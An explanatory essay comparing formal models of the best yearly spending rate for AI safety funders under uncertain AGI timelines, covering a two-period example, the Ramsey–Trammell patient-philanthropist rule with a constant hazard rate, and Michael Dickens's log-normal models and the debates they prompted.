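# How fast should AI safety money be spent? Formal models of the best spending schedule when the date of AGI is uncertain

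## The choice between spending now and investing for later

A funder who wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well has to decide when to spend a fixed amount of money. AGI means AI that can do most of the work people do. The funder can pay for safety work this year, such as research into keeping AI systems under human control, or efforts to influence the companies and governments that decide how to build them. Alternatively, the funder can invest the money and pay for more of that work later. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and money still unspent by then may be too late to help.

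A few mathematical models address how fast AI safety money should be spent. Each produces a spending schedule, a plan for how much to spend each year until AGI arrives. The spending rate is the share of the remaining fund that the funder spends in a year. At a rate of 5%, a funder with 100 spends 5 this year. If the other 95 earns 7% a year, the fund grows to 101.65 by next year, so the funder can spend at this rate indefinitely while the fund keeps growing.

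The question of whether to give now or invest for later is older than the worry about AGI. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate*, observes that philanthropists, foundations and governments commonly accept different answers, and he suspects that some bias, perhaps comfort with the status quo, explains part of the difference. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied funders who care more about later benefits than other funders do, and concluded that on standard assumptions they should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. AGI adds a deadline whose date the funder does not know.

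Large sums now depend on the answer. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running tally of grantmakers, lists $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 for Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, and an expected $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a single grant of $160 million to a new alignment research group. These figures do not give a spending rate because they leave out how much money is available to spend. If grants grow two and a half times in a year, the rate rises only if the funds behind them grow by less than that, and many of these funds rise and fall with the value of AI companies.

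### A probability for every arrival date

A timeline distribution assigns a probability to each possible arrival date of AGI. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reproduces one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo's distribution is for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, which is a higher standard than being able to do most of the work people do. Ord gives the probability for each American presidential term, starting from March 2026, and the remaining columns are calculated from those probabilities.

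| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average chance per year | Chance that AGI has still not arrived at the end | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 10% | 72% | 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 9% | 37% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 3% | 24% | 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | | | |

The average chance per year is a coarse version of the density, the height of the curve at each date. Kokotajlo's density peaks in 2028, making that the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but he puts the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. His median, the date by which the probability reaches one half, is 2030.

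The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that AGI has not arrived by time t, and so the chance that a dollar kept until t can still do any good. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. It equals the density divided by S(t). In the table, the density falls slightly from the first period to the second, while the hazard rises from 11% to 15%. If AGI has not arrived by January 2029, the 28% probability assigned to earlier dates is ruled out, leaving 72%. The 35% assigned to the next four years then becomes 35 out of 72, or 49%, which is about 15% a year.

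The near tail of the distribution is the probability that AGI arrives within the next few years, and the far tail is the probability that it arrives many decades from now or never. Kokotajlo puts 10% on arrival within one year and 10% beyond 25 years. His median is four years away, but another forecaster could have the same median and much thinner tails.

Many models use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* explains that this distribution has a fat tail, so the longer the world goes without AGI, the longer the expected remaining wait.

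### What a dollar buys

The first grants in a year go to the best projects and later ones to weaker projects, so spending has diminishing returns. The models usually represent this with a returns exponent, η, between 0 and 1, so that spending x in a year yields x to the power η of progress. A lower η means that returns diminish faster. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses η = 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending yields only 1.23 times the progress. This value is a guess by Cook, who gives a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.6 and reports taking as little as five minutes to estimate some parameters.

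There is at least a practical reason to expect the exponent η to be well below 1. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting appeal from Coefficient Giving's side, explains that funding work nobody has applied to do takes strategy and headhunting, which use far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. A funder that triples its budget in one year will therefore run short of staff before money. It can avoid this by spreading the spending over more years. With η = 0.3, spending 100 in a single year yields 3.98 units of progress, while spending 50 in each of two years yields 6.47.

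Progress raises the chance that AGI goes well, and the success curve gives that chance for each level of preparation. Cook and Corlouer draw it as an S, nearly flat when preparation is very poor, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. They also apply a discount rate, d, of 2% a year, so that later success counts for less for reasons other than the arrival of AGI, such as some other catastrophe coming first. At that rate, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

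Whether leftover money has any value after AGI depends partly on what the funder wants. Cook and Corlouer count only the probability of success, so in their model it has none. They include a "fire alarm", a short period before AGI in which funders know it is coming and can spend what is left, but their default guess is that only a tenth of the money could be spent in that time. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes instead that if AGI turns out friendly, the remaining capital can still buy good things. An earlier draft of that model gave leftover money no value, and its best schedule spent a much larger share of the budget each decade. The assumption therefore deserves more attention than it gets among the technical details.

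### Two periods, one pot

A small example shows the trade-off. A funder can split 100 between two periods, now and later. Money saved for the later period earns 7%. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the later period, which would make the saved money worthless. Otherwise, AGI arrives just after the later period, and progress from both periods counts. The example sets η to 0.3 and assumes that each unit of progress adds the same amount to the chance of success, which replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line.

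If the funder spends x now, the amount available later is y = 1.07 × (100 − x). Expected progress is

x^0.3 + 0.9 × y^0.3

The best plan makes the last dollar equally valuable in both periods. If it did more good now, the funder should move money forward; if it did more good later, the funder should hold more back. Write q for the chance that AGI arrives first and r for the growth rate of money. The condition is then

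η × x^(η − 1) = (1 − q) × (1 + r) × η × y^(η − 1)

The left side is the progress from one more dollar now. On the right, a dollar kept becomes 1 + r dollars, each buys a little progress at the later spending level, and the funder gets to use them with probability 1 − q. The η in front cancels, which leaves

(y / x)^(1 − η) = (1 − q) × (1 + r) = 0.9 × 1.07 = 0.963

With η = 0.3, later spending y is about 0.948 times current spending x. The funder spends 53 now and saves 47, which grows to 50. With this split, the last dollar buys 0.0186 units of expected progress whether it is spent now or saved for later.

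If η equals 1, a dollar yields 1 unit now and 0.963 expected units later, however much the funder has already spent, so the best plan is to spend everything now. If the return rises above 11.1%, the best plan is to invest everything, because a dollar then yields more than 1 expected unit later (0.9 × 1.111 ≈ 1). Between these cases, the exponent determines how much the best plan changes with the odds. Each cell gives the amount to spend now out of 100.

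| Returns exponent η | No chance that AGI arrives first | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49 | 53 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 47 | 54 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 61 | almost 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When returns to spending diminish quickly (η = 0.3), the best plan stays close to an even split between spending now and later. Raising the chance that the later money comes too late from zero to 50% increases spending now only from 49% to 72% of the budget. The return on investments matters even less. At a 10% chance of AGI, raising the return from 7% to 100% lowers spending now from 53% to 46%.

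Small errors here reduce expected progress only slightly. A funder who spends 70 now when 53 is best loses 1.3% of it, and one who spends 90 loses 8%. *We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal to existing donors, claims that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. With a 10% chance of AGI before the later period, spending everything now loses 36% of the progress expected under the best plan and saving everything loses 41%, so the two mistakes are about equally bad. With a 50% chance, the losses are 20% and 59%. The claim therefore holds mainly for donors who think AGI may well come before the later period.

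Real funders face many periods, and a constant hazard rate turns the same condition into a short formula for the yearly spending rate.

### Work that accumulates and work that fades

The example assumed that progress made now lasts. Published research is mostly like this. It is a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates and persists. Other work is closer to a flow, which helps only while it is going on and soon afterwards. For example, good relations with the leading AI company become less useful once another company takes the lead, and a safety test on this year's model may be little help in judging the model of three years from now.

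Cook and Corlouer also guess how fast research and influence lose their value. They assume that research loses about 3% of its value a year and that influence over AI developers fades at a continuous rate of 25% a year, halving in 2.8 years. Their second model includes direct work, which reduces risk itself rather than building capacity for later. They assume this work fades at a continuous rate of 50% a year, so 61% of it remains useful after one year and 37% after two.

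Fading changes the two-period plan because work done now has to last until AGI arrives. Let k be the share of present progress that survives to the later period. Expected progress becomes

(q + (1 − q) × k) × x^η + (1 − q) × y^η

Suppose the periods are a year apart and everything else stays as before, including η = 0.3 for every kind of work. The funder spends 52 now on something that lasts like research, 45 on something that lasts like influence and 38 on something that lasts like direct work. If the effect vanished entirely within the year, the funder would spend 4 now, because the work would help only in the 10% of cases where AGI arrives within that year. These differences are modest over one year, but over ten years at the same fading rates, research would keep 74% of its value and direct work less than 1%, so a funder who expects AGI in a decade has good reason to treat them differently.

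An AI laboratory faces a similar choice in deciding when to pause development and put its computing power into safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a later pause beats an earlier one only if safety research is more productive with stronger models and what the laboratory learned early would have lost much of its value. Better research tools play roughly the same role for the laboratory as compound interest does for a funder.

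Field building (spending on recruiting and training people) also creates a stock, but this stock can grow on its own because trained people do research and train others. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked when labour against existential risk is worth most. He found some reasons to wait, such as the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will prove useful (which he called nearsightedness), and some reasons to start early, such as the growth of the field. He advised doing more work on setting the course, self-improvement and growth over the following decade.

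### Four inputs

Every model of the spending schedule needs a probability distribution over the date of AGI, an assumption about the returns to spending, and a growth rate for invested money. A model can also include the growth of the AI safety field.

A higher probability of early AGI favours spending now, and a higher probability of late AGI favours saving some of the money. Fast-diminishing returns to spending favour spreading it evenly over the years, whatever the other inputs favour. Faster investment growth favours waiting in the two-period example, but goes with faster spending in Cook and Corlouer's larger model. Actual investment growth is also much less steady than the 7% in the example. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed the field's funding would be if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Growth of the field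 favours funding recruitment and training earlier and direct work later, provided that the people trained have enough time to do the work before AGI arrives.

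## A constant yearly chance of AGI: the patient-funder rule

In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Consumption gives enjoyment now, while saving adds to the capital that later generations live on. He reasoned that the nation should save until one more pound of saving adds as much enjoyment later as it removes today. The funder with two periods and one pot of money faced the same condition, which Ramsey applied to every future year.

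A donor can apply Ramsey's theory by replacing enjoyment with progress. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on how fast donors should spend, credits Ramsey with the original result and Oxford economist Philip Trammell with the form donors now use. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell lets the cost of doing good, the interest rate and the discount rate all change over time. His later paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024), begins with a simpler case in which one spender has a fixed budget, receives no new money, earns a constant return, discounts the future at a constant rate and plans over an infinite horizon. Most of the paper covers several funders who differ in patience, but the single-spender case is enough to give a rule.

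### Deriving the rule

Suppose the fund holds B today, and r and η have the same meanings as in the two-period example. Progress is discounted at a total rate of δ a year. Growth and discounting are both continuous, so a unit of progress t years from now counts e^(−δt) times as much as a unit today.

An extra dollar spent at time t adds η × x^(η − 1) units of progress, each of which counts for e^(−δt). To have that dollar at time t, the funder needs to set aside only e^(−rt) dollars today. So each dollar of today's money, spent at time t, yields

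η × x(t)^(η − 1) × e^((r − δ)t)

By Ramsey's condition, this amount is the same at every date in the best plan. The exponential term grows at r − δ, so the spending term has to shrink at the same rate. That happens when spending itself grows at

g = (r − δ) / (1 − η)

It remains to find the starting level. A stream of spending that starts at x and grows at g for ever costs x / (r − g) in today's money, provided that r is larger than g. The funder can afford exactly the stream that costs B, which means starting at x = (r − g) × B. The same calculation applies to whatever is left in any later year, so the share r − g never changes. Putting in the expression for g gives the rule:

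spending rate = (δ − ηr) / (1 − η)

Economists instead describe diminishing returns by a curvature, which equals 1 − η. Trammell calls it γ and writes the rule as (rγ − r + δ) / γ. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses η for the curvature, so an η of 0.7 in that essay describes the same returns as an η of 0.3 in the rule above.

### Why a yearly chance of AGI works as a discount rate

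Trammell's formula does not include AGI. We can add it by assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year (a constant hazard rate h), that progress accumulates, and that each unit of progress adds the same amount to the chance that AGI goes well.

A unit of progress made at time t helps in every case where AGI arrives after t, and in none where AGI has already come. The probability density of arrival at a later date T is h × e^(−hT), and a success at T counts for e^(−dT), where d covers reasons to discount other than AGI. Adding up all the arrival dates after t gives the expected value of the unit:

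∫ from t to ∞ of h × e^(−hT) × e^(−dT) dT = h / (h + d) × e^(−(h + d)t)

The fraction in front doesn't depend on when the funder makes progress, so it doesn't affect the best schedule. The other term is ordinary discounting at the rate h + d, so the funder can use the rule with δ = h + d. If h is 9% and d is 1%, for example, progress made five years from now counts 61% as much as progress made today.

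The best schedule stays the same even if the work fades. If progress loses its value at a rate λ, the fraction in front becomes h / (h + d + λ) and the discounting term does not change. In the example with a 9% hazard, work that fades at 50% a year is worth only a sixth as much as lasting work, whichever year it is done. Fading did favour waiting in the two-period example, because AGI most likely arrived just after the later period and early work had to last longer. Under a constant hazard, the expected wait for AGI is always the same, so this year's work and next year's have to last equally long on average.

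The assumption that success rises in proportion to progress is harder to defend. If the success curve is S-shaped, the value of a unit of progress depends on how much progress the field has already made, and the short formula no longer holds. The formula is still a fair approximation for a small funder, because a small funder moves the field only a short way along the curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

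### What the rule recommends

With r = 7% and η = 0.3, ηr is 2.1%. If δ is 5%, the rule gives a spending rate of (5 − 2.1) / 0.7, or about 4% of the fund a year, and the fund still grows by about 3% a year. If δ is 10%, the spending rate is about 11% a year, and the fund halves in 16 years.

In the table, d is 1% and the hazard rate h varies. Because the hazard rate is constant over time, the median wait until AGI is 0.69 divided by h. The last four columns give the best yearly spending rate for different returns exponents.

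| Hazard rate h | Median wait for AGI | δ | η = 0.6 | η = 0.3 | η near 0 | η = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% | no best plan | no best plan | 2% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 35 years | 3% | no best plan | 1.3% | 3% | 5% |
| 4% | 17 years | 5% | 2% | 4.1% | 5% | 6% |
| 6% | 12 years | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 9% | 8 years | 10% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 19% | 4 years | 20% | 39.5% | 25.6% | 20% | 13.5% |

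An η near 0 represents logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of progress. With a negative η, a year's progress approaches a ceiling as spending rises. The plain formula x^η fits neither case, but the rule covers both once the formula is adjusted.

When δ equals the return on investments, every column gives a spending rate of 7%, so the funder spends the growth and keeps the fund level. In the other rows, the rate depends heavily on the exponent η. As the median wait falls from 17 years to 4, the best rate rises from 2% to nearly 40% with slowly diminishing returns (η = 0.6), but only from 6% to 13.5% with a ceiling on each year's progress. At η = 0.3, an extra percentage point of hazard adds 1.4 points to the spending rate, and an extra point of investment return subtracts 0.4. Misjudging the hazard therefore throws the spending rate off by more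 than misjudging the investment return by the same amount.

Trammell measures the harm from a wrong spending rate by the share of the fund that a spender would give up to avoid it. If δ is 10% and η is 0.3, a funder who spends 5% a year instead of the optimal 11% loses 6% of the discounted progress, which is as bad as losing nearly a fifth of the fund on the first day. Spending 1% a year loses a third of the progress, equivalent to losing three quarters of the fund. Spending too fast is also harmful. A funder who spends 11% a year when δ is really 5% loses 11% of the progress, equivalent to losing about a third of the fund.

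### When waiting always looks better

When δ is 2% and η is 0.3, the rule gives a spending rate slightly below zero. A negative rate makes no sense as advice and is a sign that no best plan exists.

Any plan improves slightly if the funder delays all of it by a year and increases every payment by the year's interest. The extra 7% of money buys about 2.1% more progress, but the delay lowers the plan's value by 2%, so the postponed plan is about 0.1% better. Each further year of delay adds about another 0.1%, so no plan is the best. Yet a funder who follows this reasoning every year never spends anything and makes no progress.

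The same problem arises when choosing among constant spending rates. Compared with spending 5% a year, spending 2% yields about twice as much discounted progress, 1% four times as much, and 0.5% fourteen times as much. Below a third of a percent, the total is infinite. Trammell's general condition is that a best plan exists only if δ is larger than r(1 − γ), which equals ηr. When δ is smaller, a lower spending rate always beats a higher one, except that a rate of zero is the worst.

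In *The Philanthropist's Paradox* (2017), the philosopher Michael Plant considers a donor who doubts that the far future matters much. The donor seems rationally committed to investing, potentially until the end of time, even though they foresee this problem and expect the eventual spending to do no good. Plant calls this a paradox because he offers no solution.

AI safety models can avoid the paradox because the chance that AGI goes well cannot rise above 100%. The infinite total comes from enormous sums spent centuries from now, each assumed to add its full share to that chance. Once the success curve flattens, a larger fund stops buying more success, and postponing spending no longer helps. Ramsey had a similar difficulty. He thought it wrong to discount the enjoyment of later generations, so his totals had no limit either. He solved this by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment,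 which he called Bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it. Economists who study household spending usually avoid the problem by assuming a γ above 1, as in the last column of the table. A best plan then exists even for someone who does not discount at all.

Realistic inputs come close to the point where the rule stops giving an answer. Cook and Corlouer assume a long-run return of 8.5%, d = 2%, and η = 0.3 for research. With these values, the rule gives an answer only if the hazard rate is above 0.55% a year, which means a median wait for AGI of less than about 126 years. The rule gives no usable advice to someone who expects a longer wait, but most people who plan around AGI expect a shorter one.

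### Why the rule once favoured saving

In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell argued for a low spending rate. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that donors spend a share equal to the discount rate each year if they think that returns to spending are roughly logarithmic and that they live at a typical moment in history. This is the column for η near 0. A higher return on investments makes saved money go further, but it also makes the donor richer later, so the last dollar does less good. With logarithmic returns to spending, these two effects cancel.

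Trammell's discount rate was low because he left out pure time preference, the habit of discounting one's own later wellbeing simply because it is later. Many donors reject it. In a survey of small donors and philanthropists that Trammell cites, 44% of the 377 respondents to the question reported a rate of zero, and only 10% reported a rate of 5% or more. The remaining reasons to discount are risks that the money becomes useless. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three: an existential catastrophe, expropriation of the fund, and value drift, in which the fund's later managers stop pursuing its original aims. From what he called a cursory look at long-lived foundations and religious orders, Trammell put drift and expropriation together at about 0.5% a year. He used 1% as an example of the total rate. He estimated that effective altruist donors were then spending about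 5% of their assets a year, which he thought a little high.

Trammell also favored waiting because other people are impatient. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference") explains this with an example. If investors demand 7% a year and 2 points of that come from impatience, the cost of producing a given amount of wellbeing rises by only 5% a year. A patient donor who invests for a year can then buy about 2% more wellbeing. Trammell also expected donors to learn which projects work, and he expected some later moments to matter more than the present. He added that spending, unlike saving, cannot be reversed.

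Not all of this carries over to AI safety, because the argument from impatience depends on how fast the cost of doing good rises. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, a recent restatement of the argument for waiting, admits that nobody has a simple model or empirical evidence of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. In the rule, a cost that rises by c a year reduces the useful return from r to r − c. With a δ of 2%, a return of 7% and costs rising at 5%, the best spending rate at η = 0.3 becomes 2% a year, and the paradox of endless waiting disappears. Trammell agreed in the interview that if the price of some essential input rises faster than the fund grows, donors should buy it now while it is cheap. The time of experienced AI safety researchers could well be such an input.

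The main difference is the hazard rate, h. Advice to save made sense when AGI seemed very far away, because h then added little to a small δ. Cook and Corlouer cite earlier estimates that put the right spending rate at just over 1% a year, and they attribute the advice to save to low discount rates. At a hazard rate of 9% a year, the same rule gives a spending rate of about 10% with logarithmic returns and 11% with η = 0.3.

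A high yearly chance of AGI removes the case for patience in one of Trammell's own illustrations. He calculated that money invested at 4.4% would grow about 165,000-fold in about 279 years, enough to do more good even if given to the rich investors of that time than if given to the world's poorest people today. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and money left over at that point is worthless for the funder's purpose, the chance that the money is still useful after 279 years is less than one in a million. Even with the 165,000-fold growth, a dollar invested today is then worth only about 14 cents in expectation.

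Trammell accepted this reasoning in the interview. If transformative AI (AI that changes society drastically) was likely within a decade or so, he said, there was a fleeting opportunity to spend now. He added that AI might make everyone so rich that later philanthropy would have little left to do. If AI was further away, he thought the answer was ambiguous, because advanced AI might also raise the return on investments or make it easier for an institution to keep to its founders' aims for centuries. Those possibilities favour saving for a donor with many purposes, but not for a funder whose only aim is that AGI goes well and whose money has no use afterwards. He thought there was maybe a one in three chance that within five years he would conclude he should have recommended less saving.

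So two donors can agree on the formula and still spend at rates that differ tenfold, if one expects AGI in a century and the other within a decade.

A constant hazard is a strong claim about AGI. It implies that if the median wait is eight years today and AGI has not arrived by 2034, the median wait will still be eight years. Few forecasters believe this. In Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, the hazard rises and then falls. Economists face the same difficulty with retirees, who must spread their savings over a life of unknown length. *Retirement spending and biological age* (2018) studies how a retiree should spend when the chance of dying rises with age, and notes that the path of wealth has an explicit solution only if that chance is constant, meaning that the retiree does not age. Otherwise, this year's best spending rate also depends on the hazard in every later year, so a funder cannot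 just put the current hazard into the constant-hazard formula each year.

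## Michael Dickens's model with an uncertain date and an uncertain research requirement

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (3 August 2021), Michael Dickens handled a changing hazard rate by computer search instead of a formula. He suspected that short timelines call for faster spending on AI safety, but he distrusted this intuition because people reason badly about compound growth, so he wanted to check it by calculation.

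The simple models in Dickens's earlier essay, *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020), did not strongly favour giving either now or later. He also tried models in which extinction is a danger in every period, but could not find the best spending schedule for any of them. By his own count, he worked on the problem for about 200 hours. In his 2021 model, the danger comes only once, when AGI arrives at an unknown date. The outcome is good if researchers have done enough safety work by then, and otherwise everyone dies. With that change, he wrote a working program in an hour.

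### Six inputs and one score

Dickens treats all donors to AI safety as one funder. Every ten years the funder spends a share of the remaining money on research and invests the rest. The model covers two centuries, so the funder has twenty shares to choose. Yearly decisions would require 200, too many for the optimisation software he used. Dickens assumes that research accumulates without losing value and that any amount of money can be turned into research instantly.

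The funder knows neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research is needed for safety. The model represents each unknown with a log-normal distribution, set by a median and a spread. These four numbers, along with the starting capital and the return on investments, are the model's six inputs. The values below are illustrative.

| Input | Example value |
|---|---|
| Starting capital | $10 billion |
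| Return on investments | 5% a year |
| Median date of AGI | 30 years from now |
| Spread of that date | about a two-thirds chance of falling between 15 and 60 years |
| Median research spending needed | $10 billion |
| Spread of that amount | about a two-thirds chance of falling between $3.3 billion and $30 billion |

If the fund holds C at the start of a decade and the funder spends a share s, the fund holds C × (1 − s) × (1 + r)^10 at the start of the next. To score a schedule, the program goes through the decades one at a time. For each, it needs the chance that AGI arrives in that decade, the chance that the research so far is enough, and the logarithm of the money left, which stands for the good that the funder can do with it after a safe AGI. Extinction scores zero. The score is

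sum over all decades of (chance of arrival) × (chance that research is enough) × ln(money left)

Here are the first four decades of a schedule that spends 30% each decade, in billions of dollars. The example counts a full decade of research and interest even if AGI arrives partway through.

| Decade | Chance that AGI arrives | Research so far | Chance that it is enough | Money left | Added to the score |
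|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3.0 | 14% | 11.4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 22% | 6.4 | 34% | 13.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 22% | 10.3 | 51% | 14.8 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16% | 14.8 | 64% | 16.9 | 0.29 |

Sixteen more rows complete the score. The program then adjusts the twenty shares until it finds no schedule with a higher total.

### What the best schedules look like

Dickens reports results for three median dates. For comparison, the last column gives the constant-hazard rule's answer for the same median, with a 7% return, d = 1% and η = 0.3.

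| Median date of AGI | Best yearly spending in Dickens's model | Constant-hazard rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not come | 8% |
| About 2050 | a peak of about 3% in the decades near the median, less afterwards | 2% |
| 100 years away | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% | no best plan |

The date of 2050 came from a review of expert surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In all three cases, the funder invests everything while AGI is very unlikely, spends most heavily as the median date approaches, and slows down if that date passes without AGI. Spending slows because, under a log-normal distribution, the expected remaining time until AGI eventually grows.

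The yearly figures are slightly low. Dickens divides 30% a decade by ten to get 3% a year, but a funder who spends a constant share of the remaining money each year needs a rate of about 3.5% to spend 30% in a decade. If Dickens's 5% a year stands for half the fund in a decade, the true rate is closer to 7%.

With a median a century away, the constant-hazard rule gave no answer because waiting always looked better. Dickens's model does give one, partly because it stops after 200 years. His example of a log-normal forecast has a 50% chance of AGI within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300. With that spread and a median of 100 years, nearly a third of the probability falls after the model's 200-year limit and has no effect on the result.

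When considering whether short timelines mean faster spending, Dickens answered, "Yes. Maybe. If this model is correct. Which it's not." He defends the direction of the effect. The spending rates depend on several modeling choices that keep them low.

### Why the rates stay low

This model values leftover money, so each dollar spent on research gives up the dollar itself as well as the interest it would have earned. If AGI is certain to arrive at the end of this decade and the other example values stay the same, a funder who cares only about safety spends the whole $10 billion and gets a 50% chance of a safe AGI. A funder who maximises Dickens's score, with money counted in billions, spends only 64%. This lowers the chance of a safe AGI to 34%, but leaves the funder $5.9 billion to enjoy if the AGI is safe.

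That result depends on the unit of money, which is a defect. The logarithm of 10 (billion dollars) is 2.3, while the logarithm of 10 billion (dollars) is 23. Giving up a third of the fund lowers either number by 0.4, which is 18% of the first and less than 2% of the second. Counting in dollars, the same funder would spend 94% of the money. Changing the unit adds the same constant to the score of every outcome except extinction, which stays fixed at zero. If extinction's score also shifted by that constant, the unit would not matter. Counting in billions, a safe AGI with less than a billion dollars left would score below extinction. The essay does not specify the unit, so it is hard to judge how heavily its rates weigh leftover money against survival.

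The research requirement also favours waiting. The funder needs to pay for an unknown amount of research, and the first dollars add very little to the chance of success. With the example values, research worth 10% of the median requirement has a 2% chance of being enough, and 20% has a 7% chance. Each extra dollar adds more to the chance than the last until total research reaches about 30% of the median requirement. A fund well short of that point does better to grow first, provided AGI is unlikely to arrive in the meantime. At a 5% return, the fund grows more than elevenfold in 50 years.

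Because the model uses ten-year steps, it can't show whether to spend faster within a decade. A funder who expects AGI in two years and one who expects it in nine would both make one spending decision for the same ten years. This mattered little in 2021, when most of the probability lay further off. With Kokotajlo's forecast, about three quarters of the probability falls before 2037, so nearly the whole problem would fall within the first step. The 5% ceiling is then an average over a decade and doesn't show how much to spend this year.

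### Whether money is worth anything after AGI

The draft of Dickens's model that favoured faster spending gave leftover money no value and minimised only the chance of extinction. With short timelines and low investment returns, the best schedule was to spend a little at first and then everything at once, usually in the decade of greatest risk or shortly before it. With long timelines or high investment returns, it was best to always keep some money back. Neither version of the model penalises spending everything at once, because neither includes diminishing returns to spending within a single period.

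In the comments on the 2021 essay, William Kiely argued that the draft was the better model. He reasoned that if a friendly AGI can deal with every later danger, the future will be astronomically valuable, and the donors' remaining capital could only start space settlement slightly sooner. He appealed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. The published model breaks that rule because, in it, enough extra money afterwards can outweigh a somewhat higher risk of extinction.

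Dickens did not defend the logarithm as more accurate. He replied that he had no settled view of the world after AGI and had changed the model to get a stronger result. If a funder can spend only on AI safety, a high level of spending on it is unsurprising. The conclusion is more robust if shorter timelines still speed up spending when the money has another use. Kiely suggested splitting the money into one pot for AI safety and another for other causes, each with its own schedule. He found it odd that a single pot could go only to AI safety before AGI and to anything afterwards. Dickens answered that the restriction kept the problem solvable, and that he mainly wanted to know whether timelines matter.

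Both had a point, because they were asking different questions. The second version is worth publishing because it shows that the direction of the effect stays the same when an assumption changes, but that is a poor reason to use its rates. A funder whose only aim is a safe AGI should follow Kiely and treat 3% and 5% a year as too low, at least within this model.

Dickens himself later stopped assigning value to leftover money. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he asks how quickly he should give away his savings if they stop mattering at the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. Since he doesn't, he averages the plans for each possible date, weighted by probability. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or ten, he averages a plan of giving 20%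 of his starting wealth a year for five years with a plan of giving 10% a year for ten. He therefore gives 15% in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. For a full distribution, the share he gives in year T is the sum of P(t)/t over every year t from T onwards, where P(t) is the probability that the singularity arrives in year t.

With a median of seven years, the best schedule spends about 20% of starting wealth in the first year and less later. If the date were known to be seven years away, the first-year figure would be 14%. Uncertainty raises early giving because the possibility of a very near date increases it by more than the possibility of a distant date reduces it. The 2021 model gave 5% a year, and the difference has several causes, since the newer model also has a shorter median, yearly steps, no research threshold and no investment returns. One commenter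 thought leaving out investment returns was a serious omission because he expected funds that bet on AI to earn 50% to 100% a year. Dickens assumes about 5% after inflation and considers a fund's past success weak evidence of how it will do in the future.

The 2026 rule has its own flaw, in that it can change a donor's spending when there is no new information. Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, since each year without AGI changes the forecast. In the example with two dates, the donor learns nothing new before year five, yet recalculating leads them to give 15%, 15.3%, 16%, 17.3% and 21.3% of the starting wealth, which leaves only about 3% a year for the last five years. A plan that maximised a fixed goal would not drift like this. The averaging rule is a sensible way to hedge, but Dickens did not derive it from any measure of the good the money does.

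Other donors have argued over the same assumption. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who gives to global health, reasoned that nobody would be left to help if AGI went terribly, and nobody would need help if it went wonderfully. Caleb Maresca replied that AGI might instead make most human labour worthless, leaving billions of people in need of help while the returns to capital rise. Tristan Cook, whose model with Corlouer also has the funder spend everything before AGI, guessed that leftover capital will probably be useless. He thought human extinction or disempowerment was the most likely outcome, and he doubted that individual wealth would matter much even in good outcomes. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts the opposite, though its main concern is that capital will entrench existing powers. Donors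 might therefore be unable to do much good with their money even if capital stays powerful.

Both versions of Dickens's model assume that the arrival of AGI settles whether humanity survives, and that no later spending can change the outcome. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with Tom Davidson, MacAskill argues that AGI is not a hard deadline for spending. He thinks donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, because capable AI workers could then remove the shortage of good staff. If he is right, the useful deadline comes after AGI arrives.

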